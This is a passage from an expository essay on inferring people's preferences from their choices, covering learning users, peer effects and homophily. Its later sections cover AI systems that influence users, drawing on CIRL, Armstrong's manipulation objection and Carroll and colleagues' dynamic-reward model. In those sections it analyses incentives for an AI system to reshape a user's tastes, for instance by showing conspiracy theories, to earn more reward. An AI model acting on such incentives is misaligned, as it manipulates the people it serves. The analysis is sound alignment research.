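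Suppose her true rewards are again 1, 0.5 and 0, with β at 2. Once she knows her tastes, she chooses thrillers 67% of the time, comedies 24% and documentaries 9%. For the first 20 evenings, though, she thinks the genres are equally good and picks among them at random. After 100 evenings she has watched about 60 thrillers, 26 comedies and 14 documentaries. With σ at 1.5, the observer's estimates are 0.88, 0.46 and 0.15. After 1,000 evenings they are about 0.99, 0.49 and 0.02, because her early choices are a much smaller part of the record.

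The proof splits the observer's error into a part from chance variation in her choices and a part from her own mistakes about her tastes. If her accumulated mistakes grow like √T, his total error grows only slightly faster, so his average error per film falls towards zero. But the bound is very loose. It applies only once she has tried every genre, and it is inversely proportional to the share of her choices that go to her least-chosen genre. In this example, even if she had known her tastes from the start, the bound would guarantee an error below 0.1, with 95% confidence, only after more than 400,000 films, although the estimates would usually be that accurate much sooner.

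For the two less demanding measures, Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some method keeps the total error in the choice probabilities to the order of β√(|A|T). If they are right, the observer would also find her best genre. Averaging already gives a weaker result, because an estimate within 0.1 of every true reward can't favour a genre more than 0.2 worse than the best one, and it gives similar choice probabilities. So the main open questions are how fast the error can shrink and whether it must depend so heavily on the rarest choice.

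### When companions change the taste

All these guarantees assume that R* is fixed. Suppose instead that the friend changes which films the woman enjoys.

Copying the person's last choice is the method least harmed by changes in her taste. Each sudden change adds at most 1 to the observer's error, as long as she adapts to it herself. But low regret no longer shows that she adapts, because regret compares her with someone who always chooses the same genre. Suppose thrillers are worth 1 and comedies 0 for the first 50 of 100 evenings, and the values then swap. Watching either genre every evening yields 50 in total, so if she watches only thrillers, she has no regret, even though she enjoys nothing in the second half. An observer who copies her will keep recommending thrillers.

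The impossibility result still holds, because the possibilities still include a fixed taste. But Guo and colleagues' way around it becomes unreliable. If she drops comedies after 400 films because the friend has put her off them, the formula still gives a gap of 0.43, which measures when the friend spoke rather than how much she had liked comedies.

Averaging mixes the old taste with the new, as it did with the restaurant bookings, and can produce a ranking she never had. Suppose thrillers, comedies and documentaries are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to her for 500 evenings. The friend then gets her interested in documentaries, and the values become 0, 0.5 and 1. Even if she knows her tastes throughout, over the whole record she chooses thrillers and documentaries about 38% of the time each, and comedies 24%. The observer estimates the values as 0.57, 0.36 and 0.57 and concludes that she likes comedies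 least, although they were her second choice in both periods.

The proof requires the learner's distance from R* to shrink over time, and here no fixed R* satisfies that condition. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) similarly shows that a recommender system's total loss grows like T^(1/2 + γ), where a larger γ means that the user learns more slowly. When γ reaches 1/2, the user's learning may never converge and the system's average loss need not fall. If companions keep changing the user's taste, the system faces the same difficulty as with a user who never learns.

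### Telling discovery from change

An observer can't determine whether a person has discovered what she likes or adopted a new goal just by fitting a flexible model of learning. Tian and colleagues infer how a person's internal model develops without assuming a learning rule, but they use the same changing quantity for both cases. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) separates the two by assuming that the true reward is fixed and that a person's beliefs about it respond to experience. It infers both the reward and how those beliefs change, and applies the method to decisions about who receives a donated liver, where medical knowledge has changed over the years. If the doctors' priorities had changed, the method could represent that change as learning.

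Further data can help because learning from experience follows a pattern. Giles and Chan's simulated learners average their experiences, so each new one counts for less. Someone who has watched 300 thrillers with an average value of 1 would need to watch another 300 with a value of 0 to lower her estimate to 0.5. If she stops watching thrillers the week she meets the friend, it is probably not because she has learned from experience that she dislikes them. That explanation is more plausible for genres she has hardly tried. Yao and colleagues likewise assume that a person's judgement of an item is reliable only if she has experienced similar items.

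The observer could also ask her to rate each film straight after watching it. If she is discovering a fixed taste, her ratings of comedies should stay at about the same level while she chooses them more or less often. If her taste is changing, her ratings should change too. Adding ratings gives better evidence than choices alone, but ratings can follow other people's opinions, as in the experiments with photographs of faces. A rising rating could also mean that she has learnt to appreciate comedies, which Stigler and Becker would count as a gain in skill.

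If she returns to her old choices once the friend has left, that would also be evidence against discovery. If she keeps the new ones, she may have discovered a taste she already had or acquired a new one.

Some cases are hard to classify even with full information about what happened. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of how well AI agents work with users, includes preferences that form only when the agent reveals something. In one example, a user shopping for running shoes first hears of carbon-fibre plates when the agent mentions a shoe that has one, and realises that she wants them. She may have found a way to get the speed she always wanted, or the agent's suggestion may have created a new want.

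A person's choices can also settle before she has discovered her tastes. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer who has fixed but unknown tastes, and a company that chooses the bundles she experiences. Suppose she overestimates her liking for thrillers by 0.3 and underestimates her liking for comedies by 0.3, and a film service offers her only films that are half of each. The errors cancel, so every film is on average as good as she expected. She has no reason to correct either estimate, and her behaviour would look like that of someone who had finished learning.

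In their model, people learn fastest when they experience one thing at a time, and the same reasoning applies to companions. If the woman watches documentaries only with the friend and sees the friend only for documentaries, she learns only how much she enjoys the two together. An evening worth 1 could be 0.8 from the film and 0.2 from the company, or the reverse. To find out which, she would have to watch a documentary alone or see the friend without one. Until she does, the observer can't learn it from her either.

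## Separating a person's preferences from the influence of peers

An observer who watches only one person has to guess how a friend influenced her choices. If he also records what the friend does, he can check whether her choices follow the friend's. Economists call the effect of associates' choices on a person's own choice a peer effect, and they have tried for decades to measure it without running experiments. This is difficult because friends behave alike for many reasons, often without either copying the other.

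In an example from *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1991), a teenager may leave school early because her classmates are leaving. She may instead be responding to her classmates' family backgrounds, regardless of what the classmates do. Or they may all be leaving because the school is bad.

### The reflection problem

Suppose that everyone in a large group of friends influences everyone else. Let y be the number of Italian dinners a person eats each month, and x a trait the group cannot change, such as how many years she has lived in Italy. The standard linear model is

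y = α + βȳ + γx̄ + δx + e

Here ȳ and x̄ are the group's averages, and e is an error that averages zero. β is the effect of what the others do, γ the effect of their traits, and δ the effect of her own trait.

The trouble is that ȳ comes from the same equation. Averaging both sides over the group gives ȳ = α + βȳ + γx̄ + δx̄, and therefore

ȳ = (α + (γ + δ)x̄) / (1 − β)

So the group's average behaviour is an exact linear function of its average trait, and the observer never sees one vary without the other. Substituting this into the first equation leaves

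y = α/(1 − β) + [(γ + βδ)/(1 − β)]x̄ + δx + e

The observer can estimate three coefficients from this equation, but there are four unknowns. The last coefficient gives him δ. The other two are not enough to determine α, β and γ.

Suppose the three estimates are 2, 1 and 1. They fit a group in which α is 2, β is 0 and γ is 1. These people ignore what their friends eat, but they eat more Italian food if their friends have lived in Italy, perhaps because such friends know what to order. The estimates fit equally well if α is 1, β is 0.5 and γ is 0, so that people respond only to what their friends eat.

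The two explanations predict different results if somebody intervenes. Suppose a discount makes each person want one more Italian dinner a month, whatever the others do. The average rises by 1 in the first group, but by 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 in the second, because people there also respond to each other's extra dinners. The explanations also give different predictions for how much Italian food a person would eat without her friends' influence.

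Manski gave the name "reflection problem" to the difficulty of telling whether a group's average behaviour influences its members, comparing that average to a low-resolution mirror image of their behaviour. Even in his 1991 model, which leaves out the group's traits, it can be impossible to recover β, the effect of the group's average behaviour on a member's behaviour. He found that an observer who doesn't already know which groups people belong to cannot infer the groups from behaviour, or even establish that groups matter. For example, if a researcher assumes that students compare themselves with others of the same ability and ethnicity, the data will be consistent with students simply matching their group's average achievement and ability having no direct effect. If she assumes instead that the group is everyone of the same ethnicity, and that both traits can affect achievement directly,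 the same data will be consistent with the group having no influence.

According to *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993), the published version of the paper, the prospects for identifying social influence are better when the traits that define groups are moderately related to the traits that affect behaviour. Manski thought economists could keep doubting social influence while sociologists kept treating it as fundamental, because data on behaviour could not easily settle the matter.

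### Friends of friends

The derivation relies on everyone having the same group, but real friends seldom have all the same friends. The woman's friend may have a brother whom the woman has never met. *Identification of peer effects through social networks* (Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin, 2009) showed that such gaps are generally enough to separate β from γ.

Take a chain in which the woman responds only to the friend, and the friend only to the brother. Substituting each person's equation into the next gives the effect of one extra year in Italy on the woman's monthly dinners:

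- If she spent the year there herself, the effect is δ.
- If the friend did, it is γ + βδ.
- If the brother did, it is β(γ + βδ).

Dividing the effect of the brother's past on the woman by the effect of the friend's past on her gives β, because the brother's past can affect her only by changing what the friend eats. In the example above, if people ignore what their friends eat, the brother's year in Italy has no effect on her. If β is 0.5 and γ is 0, the brother's year adds 0.25 dinners a month, half as much as the friend's year does.

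Bramoullé and colleagues applied the method to American secondary school students who had named their best friends. Students took part in more sports, arts and clubs when their friends did. The result depends on knowing who influences whom. If the brother sometimes joins the two women for dinner, he affects both women directly and the ratio no longer gives β. The method allows for unmeasured causes of behaviour that a whole network shares, such as a school with many clubs. The researchers had to assume that all other unmeasured causes were unrelated to the traits of the students and their friends.

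Even a correct estimate of β does not show why people follow their friends. A student may join a club to fit in, or because clubs are more fun with friends. *Peer Effects in Networks*, a later survey by Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin, states that the "microfoundations are generally not identified", meaning that researchers usually cannot tell from the data which reasons are behind a peer effect.

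### Similar people become friends

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, start from a question that parents ask, "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Ian might jump because his friend Joey inspires him. Or the two may have become friends through a shared love of roller coasters, and both would jump because they like thrills. Or both might jump because the bridge is collapsing. Restraining Joey makes Ian less likely to jump in the first case, but makes no difference in the other two.

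Homophily, the tendency of similar people to become friends, can look like influence. Suppose half the population are adventurous eaters, who have an 80% chance of trying a new restaurant in any given month, while everyone else has a 20% chance. People make friends only with their own kind, and nobody influences anybody. If Joey tried a new restaurant last month, he is probably adventurous, so his friend Ian probably is too, and Ian has a 68% chance of trying one this month. If Joey did not, Ian's chance is 32%.

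Taking Ian's past behaviour into account does not solve the problem. Among people who didn't try a new restaurant last month, those whose friend tried one have a 50% chance of trying one this month, compared with 24% for the rest. One month's behaviour reveals only part of a person's character, and their friend's behaviour reveals more of it.

Shalizi and Thomas prove that when a hidden trait affects both friendship and behaviour, an observer cannot isolate influence without further assumptions. Measuring more traits helps only if the measurements capture every part of the hidden trait that affects behaviour, or every part that affects friendship. They discuss a study that matched users of an instant messaging service on 46 characteristics, and point out that something unmeasured could still have affected both friendship and behaviour. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational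 data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both were recently injured, and who both gain weight because of their injuries, which few records of friendships would include.

The order of events doesn't show whether the friend changed the woman's preferences either, because a trait we can't observe can make her behaviour change over time. She may have met her friend at an Italian cookery class that she joined because her interest in the food was already growing.

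One test for peer influence uses friendships that only one person reports. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas a shared environment should affect both equally. Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people who had a hidden trait but did not influence each other. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the difference between the two directions still had the sign that influence would produce. With a valid test, this would happen in about half the runs.

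The opposite mistake is also possible. In another of their simulations, people belonged to one of two social types and mostly had friends of their own type. They made their first choices by coin flip, then copied their friends at random. Before long, each type tended towards a particular choice, although type had no direct effect on anyone's choice. Later in the same run, the association reversed. An analyst who pools records from similar people to infer what they want could therefore mistake a local fashion for a preference shared by everyone of that type.

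### Randomised exposure

Experimenters can rule out homophily by assigning people to groups at random, since people then don't choose their companions. But random assignment alone doesn't solve the reflection problem, because a randomly assigned companion still has both traits and behaviour. To isolate the effect of behaviour, an experimenter has to change it directly, for example by giving free Italian dinners to the friends of people chosen by lottery. The Music Lab experimenters did something similar when they randomised which download counts visitors saw.

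When an experiment is impossible, Shalizi and Thomas suggest splitting the network into random halves, using one half's past behaviour to predict the other's behaviour, and averaging the results over many splits. Under their assumptions, this would detect influence even with homophily, but they warn that it might need a lot of data. The method also shows only that influence exists somewhere in the network.

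Another way to separate preferences from peer influence is to record the same few people's behaviour over a long period. Suppose Ian is adventurous and tries new restaurants 80% of the time, whether or not Joey did so the month before. Comparing the months after Joey tried one with the months after he didn't shows that Joey has no effect on Ian, even though comparing Ian with other people suggests that he does. This works only if Ian's hidden traits, and their effects on what he does, stay the same throughout the record.

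### Peers who change attention and peers who change preference

In *Peer Effects in Consideration and Preferences* (2019, revised 2026), Kashaev, Lazzati and Xiao use such records to find out who influences whom and how. In their model, everyone has a current choice, such as the place where they last had dinner. At random moments, one person reconsiders. A default option, such as eating at home, always comes to mind. Each other option comes to mind or not, independently of the rest, and she picks from those that do. Each of her peers may affect which options come to mind, how she ranks them, or both.

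Suppose the woman can eat at home, at the Thai restaurant or at the Italian one. Each restaurant comes to mind 40% of the time, or 80% if a colleague ate there last. The friend affects only how she ranks the options she has in mind. She is equally likely to pick any of them, except that a restaurant where the friend ate last gets three times the weight of any other. The observer sees only how often she picks each option, given where her colleagues and friend last ate.

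He first finds out whose choices affect hers. When everyone else last ate at home, she chooses Italian 17.3% of the time. This rises to 34.7% if only the colleague has been to the Italian restaurant, and to 27.6% if only the friend has. A neighbour's dinners make no difference, so the neighbour is not one of her peers.

To find out how each peer affects her, he repeats the comparison for occasions when the other peer last ate at the Thai restaurant.

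| Who switches from home to Italian | Her chance of choosing Italian, other peer at home | Her chance of choosing Italian, other peer at Thai |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 17.3% → 34.7% (× 2.00) | 15.2% → 30.4% (× 2.00) |
| Friend | 17.3% → 27.6% (× 1.59) | 14.7% → 25.2% (× 1.72) |

Her chance of choosing Italian is the chance that it comes to mind, multiplied by the chance that she picks it once it has. The colleague doubles the chance that it comes to mind, whatever is happening at the Thai restaurant. The friend changes the chance that she then picks it, which depends on what else has come to her mind. The observer can summarise each row by a cross-difference, which is the change in the logarithm of her probability in the right-hand column minus the change in the left-hand one. This is zero for the colleague and about 0.08 for the friend. It is always zero for a peer who affects only attention,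 and nonzero for one who affects preferences unless the effects cancel exactly.

The friend might also affect her attention, so the observer checks whether the colleague's effect changes when the friend has also just been to the Italian restaurant. If the friend has no effect on attention, the colleague's visit still doubles her chance of choosing it; otherwise, the factor should change. In an example from Kashaev and colleagues, an option comes to mind with a probability of 1/8 when no attention peer has chosen it, 1/2 when one has and 3/4 when two have, so the first peer multiplies the probability by 4 and the second by only 1.5.

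### Removing an option without removing it

The observer would learn more about her ranking if he could close the Thai restaurant and see what she did. He can work this out from the colleague's dinners. Let t be the factor by which the colleague's visit to the Thai restaurant raises the chance that it comes to mind, which the observer finds from how often she chooses Thai. Her chance of choosing Italian if the Thai restaurant did not exist is then

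P\* = [P(Italian | colleague at Thai) − t·P(Italian | colleague at home)] / (1 − t)

With t = 2 this is (14.7% − 2 × 17.3%)/(1 − 2), or 20% using unrounded figures. The observer is extending a straight line. Doubling the attention she gives the Thai restaurant lowers how often she chooses the Italian one by 2.7 percentage points, so reducing that attention to zero must raise that frequency by 2.7 points. He needs to know only that her attention doubled, not that it rose from 40% to 80%. Each additional peer who affects only attention lets him remove one more option.

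With only the Italian restaurant and home left, the 20% is the chance that Italian comes to mind times the chance that she prefers it to eating at home. It could be 40% × 50%, which is correct here, or 50% × 40%. The observer needs one outside fact to choose between them. Kashaev et al. suggest that in some settings people are certain to consider an option that all their attention peers have chosen. That assumption would be wrong in this example, because Italian comes to mind only 80% of the time after the colleague's visit. An observer who assumed 100% would conclude that she slightly prefers to eat at home, although she has no preference.

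If the outside fact is right, he recovers who affects her and how, the chance that each option comes to mind, and how she chooses among the options she has in mind. But "preference" in this model covers anything that changes what she picks from those options. So with this method he can separate attention from the other explanations for her move to Italian food, but he cannot tell whether the friend gave her information, wanted her company there or changed her taste.

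### What the observer has to assume

The method relies on several conditions that a group of friends may not meet:

- The network is fixed. Nobody gains or loses a peer during the record, so the woman's record would have to begin after she met the friend.
- The rules of influence are stable. The same choices by her peers always have the same effect on what comes to mind and on how she ranks it.
- The record is long. Ten people with three options each have 59,049 possible combinations of current choices, and the observer has to see the woman reconsider many times in each of the combinations he compares.
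- People reconsider one at a time. This helps the observer work out the probabilities from records taken at fixed intervals, such as every Monday, but it excludes two friends who decide together where to eat.

To separate attention from preference, the observer also needs at least two peers and two options besides the default. In addition, considering an option last week without choosing it must not make the friend more likely to consider it this week. This is implausible if, for example, she nearly booked the Italian restaurant last Friday. Without this condition, her past choices would be linked to the options she now considers, and the observer would have trouble separating the two kinds of influence.

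A long record removes the confusion caused by fixed hidden traits, but not the confusion caused by outside events that affect several people at once. If a magazine praises Italian food for a month, the woman and a neighbour may both eat more of it. An observer who doesn't know about the magazine could mistake the neighbour for one of her peers.

### Two tea chains

Kashaev and colleagues applied their model to Heytea and Nayuki, the two leading chains in China's high-end tea drink market. They tracked the chains' store openings in 71 cities until the end of 2020, and treated each chain in each city as a separate decision-maker that could open a store or do nothing.

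With only one option besides the default, cross-differences cannot separate attention from preference. The researchers therefore assumed that existing stores in a city affect the profit a chain expects from a new one there, while stores in nearby cities affect only whether its managers think of that city. They estimated the attention links between cities from the data and found 266.

The average probability that managers considered a given city rose from 0.5% at the start of the record to 2.7% by the end of 2020 for Heytea, and from 2.9% to 82% for Nayuki. A model in which managers always consider every city gave much lower estimates of the cities' attractiveness than this one, because under that assumption every store that a chain did not open is a sign of low expected profit. When managers considered every city all the time in a simulation, both chains were present in about half the cities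 in less than a year.

These figures depend on assumptions that are hard to check. The data do not show when managers considered a city and decided against it, so the researchers had to assume how often the chains made decisions. Their main results held when they changed another assumption and let a chain's own stores in nearby cities affect its expected profit. As anecdotal support, they cite Heytea's 2020 announcement that it would keep concentrating on the largest cities and provincial capitals. But a company that has decided to stay out of smaller cities has presumably considered them. If so, the model, which is meant to separate preference from lack of attention, misclassifies a preference as a lack of attention.

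### Choosing whom to follow

Chambers, Cuhadaroglu and Masatlioglu (2023) also recover who influences whom from choices, but in their model peers change preferences directly and don't affect which options people consider, as Kashaev and colleagues explain. If the colleague only reminded the woman of the Italian restaurant, an analyst using such a model would conclude that the colleague had changed her preferences. A 2025 paper by the same three economists measures people's effects on each other from changes in who belongs to the group, according to *Discrete Choice with Endogenous Peer Selection* (Kashaev and Lazzati, 2026).

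In Kashaev and Lazzati's model, each person has a fixed set of potential peers. Whenever she reconsiders her choice, she pays attention to some of them and ignores the rest. Her chance of noticing a peer can depend on whether they both currently make the same choice. She considers every option, but only the peers she notices affect how she ranks the options.

This adds another ambiguity. Suppose the woman chooses Italian 50% of the time when she ignores the friend and 75% when she follows her. If she follows the friend half the time, she chooses Italian 62.5% of the time. She would also do so if she always followed the friend but the friend influenced her less. Kashaev and Lazzati show that an observer can separate how often people follow a peer from how strongly they respond if one of two further conditions holds. Either similar people must have different numbers of potential peers, or peers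 must not affect the appeal of some outside option, such as doing nothing.

In a simple version of their model, people with similar preferences make even more similar choices when they pay more attention to peers who choose as they do. An observer can study this kind of homophily because it depends on choices he can see. But the set of potential peers is fixed, so the model doesn't explain how the woman and her friend met. The researchers applied the model to five fast-food chains in China and found that managers' attention to competitors varied widely, and that ignoring some competitors led chains to expand too much.

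### When others change only the situation

Other people can also change what someone does without changing what she wants. Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards of people who act in the same environment and respond to one another. In this setting, each person has a fixed reward function, which may depend on what the others do. The others' behaviour is part of her situation, and changes in it can even help the observer infer her rewards.

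Suppose an Italian dinner is worth 3 to the woman if the friend turns up and 0 otherwise. If the friend turns up half the time, the dinner is worth 1.5 on average, and the woman behaves as if it were worth 1.5 whether or not the friend came. If the friend starts turning up 80% of the time, the average rises to 2.4, even though the woman's reward function hasn't changed. The observer can then tell the two cases apart, because a dinner worth 1.5 regardless of the friend would still be worth 1.5.

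*What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) shows how much variation an observer needs to infer a company's profits when they depend on what its rivals do. With two possible situations, two actions for the company and two for a single rival, the observer needs to see at least three different patterns of behaviour by the rival, as well as a change in how actions lead to later situations. If the rival's patterns differ only slightly, the observer can still infer the profits in principle, but needs an enormous amount of data. In the simplest case, a tenth of the variation requires about a hundred times as much data.

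Their example from American air travel shows how severe this can be. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the cases in which they could have compared its behaviour with American Airlines', so the data contain little about what American Airlines does when Southwest is absent. Even the best of the estimates that depended on the rival had a margin of uncertainty almost six times as wide as the whole range of behaviour in the data. The woman's record would have the same weakness if her friend came to nearly every dinner, because the observer could learn little about what she likes when she eats alone.

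Whether a change counts as a new situation or a new preference depends partly on how the observer writes the model. If the woman's ranking depends only on where the friend last ate, the observer can include that in the state and keep her reward function fixed, much as Stigler and Becker's defenders do with changing tastes. The two approaches still differ in how people make decisions. The companies in Liu and Lin's game consider what will happen later, while the people in Kashaev and colleagues' model react to what their peers are doing now without looking ahead.

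### A stable rule instead of a stable preference

Kashaev and colleagues allow the woman's ranking to change from one dinner to the next, but only in response to her peers' choices and always by the same rule. This is a weaker assumption than a stable preference, which is the special case in which her peers' choices don't affect her ranking. But the observer needs a much longer record and has to know what everyone else chose.

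A stable rule allows only some kinds of change. In the basic model, the friend's influence ends as soon as she eats somewhere else. An extension lets a limited number of past choices matter too, so her influence can last a while longer. But if the friend permanently changes the woman's taste in March, the woman will choose differently in June than she did in January, even if everyone's recent choices are the same both times. No rule based only on recent choices can account for this, so the observer's estimates will average the old taste with the new one.

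The experiments on social influence offer some support for stable rules over short periods. Most of the effects faded, and Garvert and colleagues' participants moved towards one partner and then back towards another. Over longer periods, the rule probably changes. In Moutoussis and colleagues' model, halving a typical participant's uncertainty about her own taste reduces her move towards a partner from 36% of the way to 12%. A person still discovering what she likes would therefore become harder to influence as she learns, even if her taste never changed. The rule should be most stable in people who know what they want, but others also influence these people least, so the observer would need more data to detect any effect.

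The method seems better suited to settings where people make many choices before their relationships change. Kashaev and colleagues suggest a gaming platform on which players can see what their friends last played. A regular player might make hundreds of choices in a few months. The woman and her friend make only about fifty Friday bookings a year, and in that time they could grow closer, fall out or start ignoring each other's advice about restaurants.

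An observer can test whether the rule of influence is stable by estimating it separately from the first and second halves of the record. Each estimate uses only half the data, so the observer may easily miss a real change. If the two estimates clearly disagree, the observer knows that the rule changed, but then has to assume something about how such rules change.

The rule is also less likely to hold if one of the peers is trying to influence her. Kashaev and colleagues assume that nobody chooses an option to affect what others do. A friend who praises the Italian restaurant because she wants company there breaks that assumption. So would an AI assistant that learns which suggestions the woman tends to follow.

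## When the observing system also influences the person

An assistant that suggests restaurants to the woman also influences where she eats, so the bookings it learns from partly result from its own suggestions. Suppose she likes Thai and Italian food equally, but on 30% of Fridays she is tired and accepts whatever the assistant suggests. Her first few bookings happen to be Italian, so the assistant starts to suggest the Italian restaurant every week. She now books it on all the tired Fridays and half of the others, or 65% of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice with β at 1 and ignores the suggestions will infer that she prefers Italian food by ln(65/35), or about 0.62 units, which seems to justify the suggestions.

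The assistant can easily break this loop by suggesting each restaurant on a random half of Fridays. She then books Italian 65% of the time after an Italian suggestion and 35% of the time after the other, so the assistant can detect that she has no preference. Random suggestions are less helpful if they also change what she enjoys, because the assistant is then changing the preferences it is trying to measure. Its designers also have to decide whether it should serve the tastes she had before or the ones it gave her.

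### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which treats the person and the AI system as two players in a game. They act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which is the person's. At the start, only the person knows the reward function, and the system has a prior over the possibilities. Sharing a reward gives the person a reason to teach and the system a reason to learn. The woman might turn down a convenient booking to make her taste clear, and the assistant might ask her a question before it books.

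The reward function is fixed before the game begins, so the system's actions can affect what it learns about the function but cannot change the function.

Armstrong (2016) objected in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* that a system whose goal depends on what it learns has an incentive to control what it learns. If it can predict and manipulate people, it could get them to confirm, in words or actions, whichever reward function is easiest to maximise.

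The commenters Paul Christiano and jessicata replied that this cannot happen if the system treats the reward as fixed in advance. In jessicata's example, a system can give a person heroin. It assigns a 40% probability to her liking heroin. Taking it is worth 5 to her if she likes it and −5 if she doesn't, and going without is worth 0. The system also assumes that she will report her taste correctly 80% of the time, whatever it does. Giving her heroin is worth 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 on average, so the system doesn't give it to her.

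The system also doesn't expect to gain by influencing her report. It assigns a 44% probability to her saying that she likes heroin, which would raise its estimate from 40% to 73%, and a 56% probability to her saying the opposite, which would lower it to 14%. The probability-weighted average of the two estimates is still 40%. A Bayesian learner can never expect its estimate to move in a particular direction, as long as nothing it does affects the reward in its model.

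In reality, someone who has taken heroin may well ask for more, whatever she thought of it before. Suppose a system had a second, accurate model of behaviour, which predicted that she would certainly say she liked it. If the system judged outcomes by the estimate it would hold after she said so, heroin would be worth 0.73 × 5 − 0.27 × 5, or about 2.3, and the system would give her the drug. jessicata suggested that Armstrong had this kind of system in mind, and added that nobody seemed to have proposed building one. Armstrong replied that he meant a different system, which could conclude that she likes heroin whenever someone forces it on her. Her behaviour then looks perfectly rational, and her reward function never changes. Defenders of fixed tastes similarly let a single function depend on a person's experience.

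The replies seem right about CIRL as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined it. But the system's lack of incentive to manipulate the person depends on its assumption that her reward is fixed, which may be false. If the assistant's suggestions gradually and unintentionally give the woman a taste for Italian food, a model with a fixed reward will treat her new bookings as evidence that she always liked it.

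### Rewards that the system can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption of a fixed reward. Their model, the Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), has five parts:

- a set S of states of the outside world
- a set Θ of cognitive states, where each cognitive state θ covers everything about the person that affects how she evaluates events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions
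- a set A of actions, which here belong to the AI system and not to the person
- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the chance of each next state of the world and of the person
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each cognitive state

The system acts for H steps, where H is the horizon. Because θ includes beliefs, the reward function in this model can change without a change in preferences. For example, if the friend tells the woman that a chef has left, her θ changes even though her tastes do not.

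An analyst could instead make θ part of the state and use a single reward function. That function usually scores each moment by the person's θ at that moment, which implicitly assumes that only the person's evaluation at the time counts. A DR-MDP keeps the reward functions separate, so the analyst can also ask how the woman would rate, by her present tastes, a future in which her tastes are different. Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function she could come to have.

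### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and one step without exposure turns him back. His two selves score the system's actions as follows:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | −100 | +100 |

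Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's rewards as he experiences them. The first exposure scores −100, because original Bob evaluates it. Every later one scores +100, because by then he is a conspiracy theorist. Over H steps, constant exposure therefore earns

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

while doing nothing earns 10H. With two steps, exposure earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20. With three steps, exposure earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30, so exposure is better at any horizon above 2. Over ten steps it wins by 800 to 100. Original Bob would have rated those ten exposures at −1,000, but his opinion counted only once, because he was there for only one of them.

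This result depends on comparing one self's rewards with another's. As the first section explained, a person's choices do not determine the scale of her rewards. If conspiracy-theorist Bob's rewards were a tenth as large, he would still rank the two actions in the same order, but exposure would earn 10H − 110 and never beat doing nothing. A defender of summed rewards might say that original Bob should have given exposure a lower score if he minded it so much. Carroll and colleagues reply that conspiracy-theorist Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two selves could keep outbidding each other forever.

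Summing momentary rewards can even favour influencing a person who would prefer inaction both before and after being influenced. In another example from the same paper, a person in an ordinary state scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Influence puts him in a state where he scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. He prefers inaction in both states. But over three steps, doing nothing gives a total of 15, while influencing him twice and then stopping gives 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system influences him because he scores both options higher once influenced.

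The rewards and transitions alone may not determine the right objective. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with exactly the same rewards. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has some energy, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Many people who would protect Bob from the system would let the trainer nudge Diana, but no rule based only on the rewards and transitions can treat the two cases differently.

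### How far ahead the system plans

Whether a system influences someone depends on how she would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare each policy with one that always does nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the different ways her reward function could develop over time. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it influences her. These definitions cover side effects as well as deliberate steering, because both change the person.

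The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a system that sums momentary rewards has an influence incentive. The person must have two possible reward functions and start with the first, the outcome of each action must be certain, and the change to the second reward function must be permanent. Some policy must also earn a higher long-run average reward per step after the change, as judged by the new self, than the system could ever earn without causing the change, as judged by the old self. Every best policy then causes the change if the horizon is long enough.

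The reason is that the system gives up reward only while it is changing her, but collects the gain at every later step. Suppose the assistant earns a reward of 1.5 each Friday from the woman's present tastes. By recommending an unfamiliar restaurant for three weeks, at a reward of only 0.5 a week, it could permanently change her taste and earn 1.6 a week afterwards. Over H Fridays, influencing her earns 1.6H − 3.3 and leaving her alone earns 1.5H, so influence earns more in total once H reaches 34. Even a tiny weekly gain is enough if the assistant plans far enough ahead. The theorem doesn't cover Bob because his change is reversible, but similar arithmetic applies to him.

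Shortening a system's planning horizon does not reliably prevent it from influencing people. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps or is rewarded late, but it also makes the system ignore later harms. A misleading headline, for example, gets a click now but makes the reader trust later recommendations less. A system that plans only one step ahead will use such headlines, while one that plans further ahead may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon could also make new kinds of influence worthwhile, such as encouraging addictive habits. In one of their constructed examples, influence is optimal only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

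It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a video service always picks the video with the highest predicted watching time for the whole session, and regularly retrains its predictions on the results. The service chooses only the next video each time, but Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as planning over the whole session.

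### Judging everything by the first self

A natural response is to learn the person's initial preferences and judge everything by them. The system would then seem to have no reason to change her, since her later preferences don't count. If Bob starts as his original self, the system does leave him alone.

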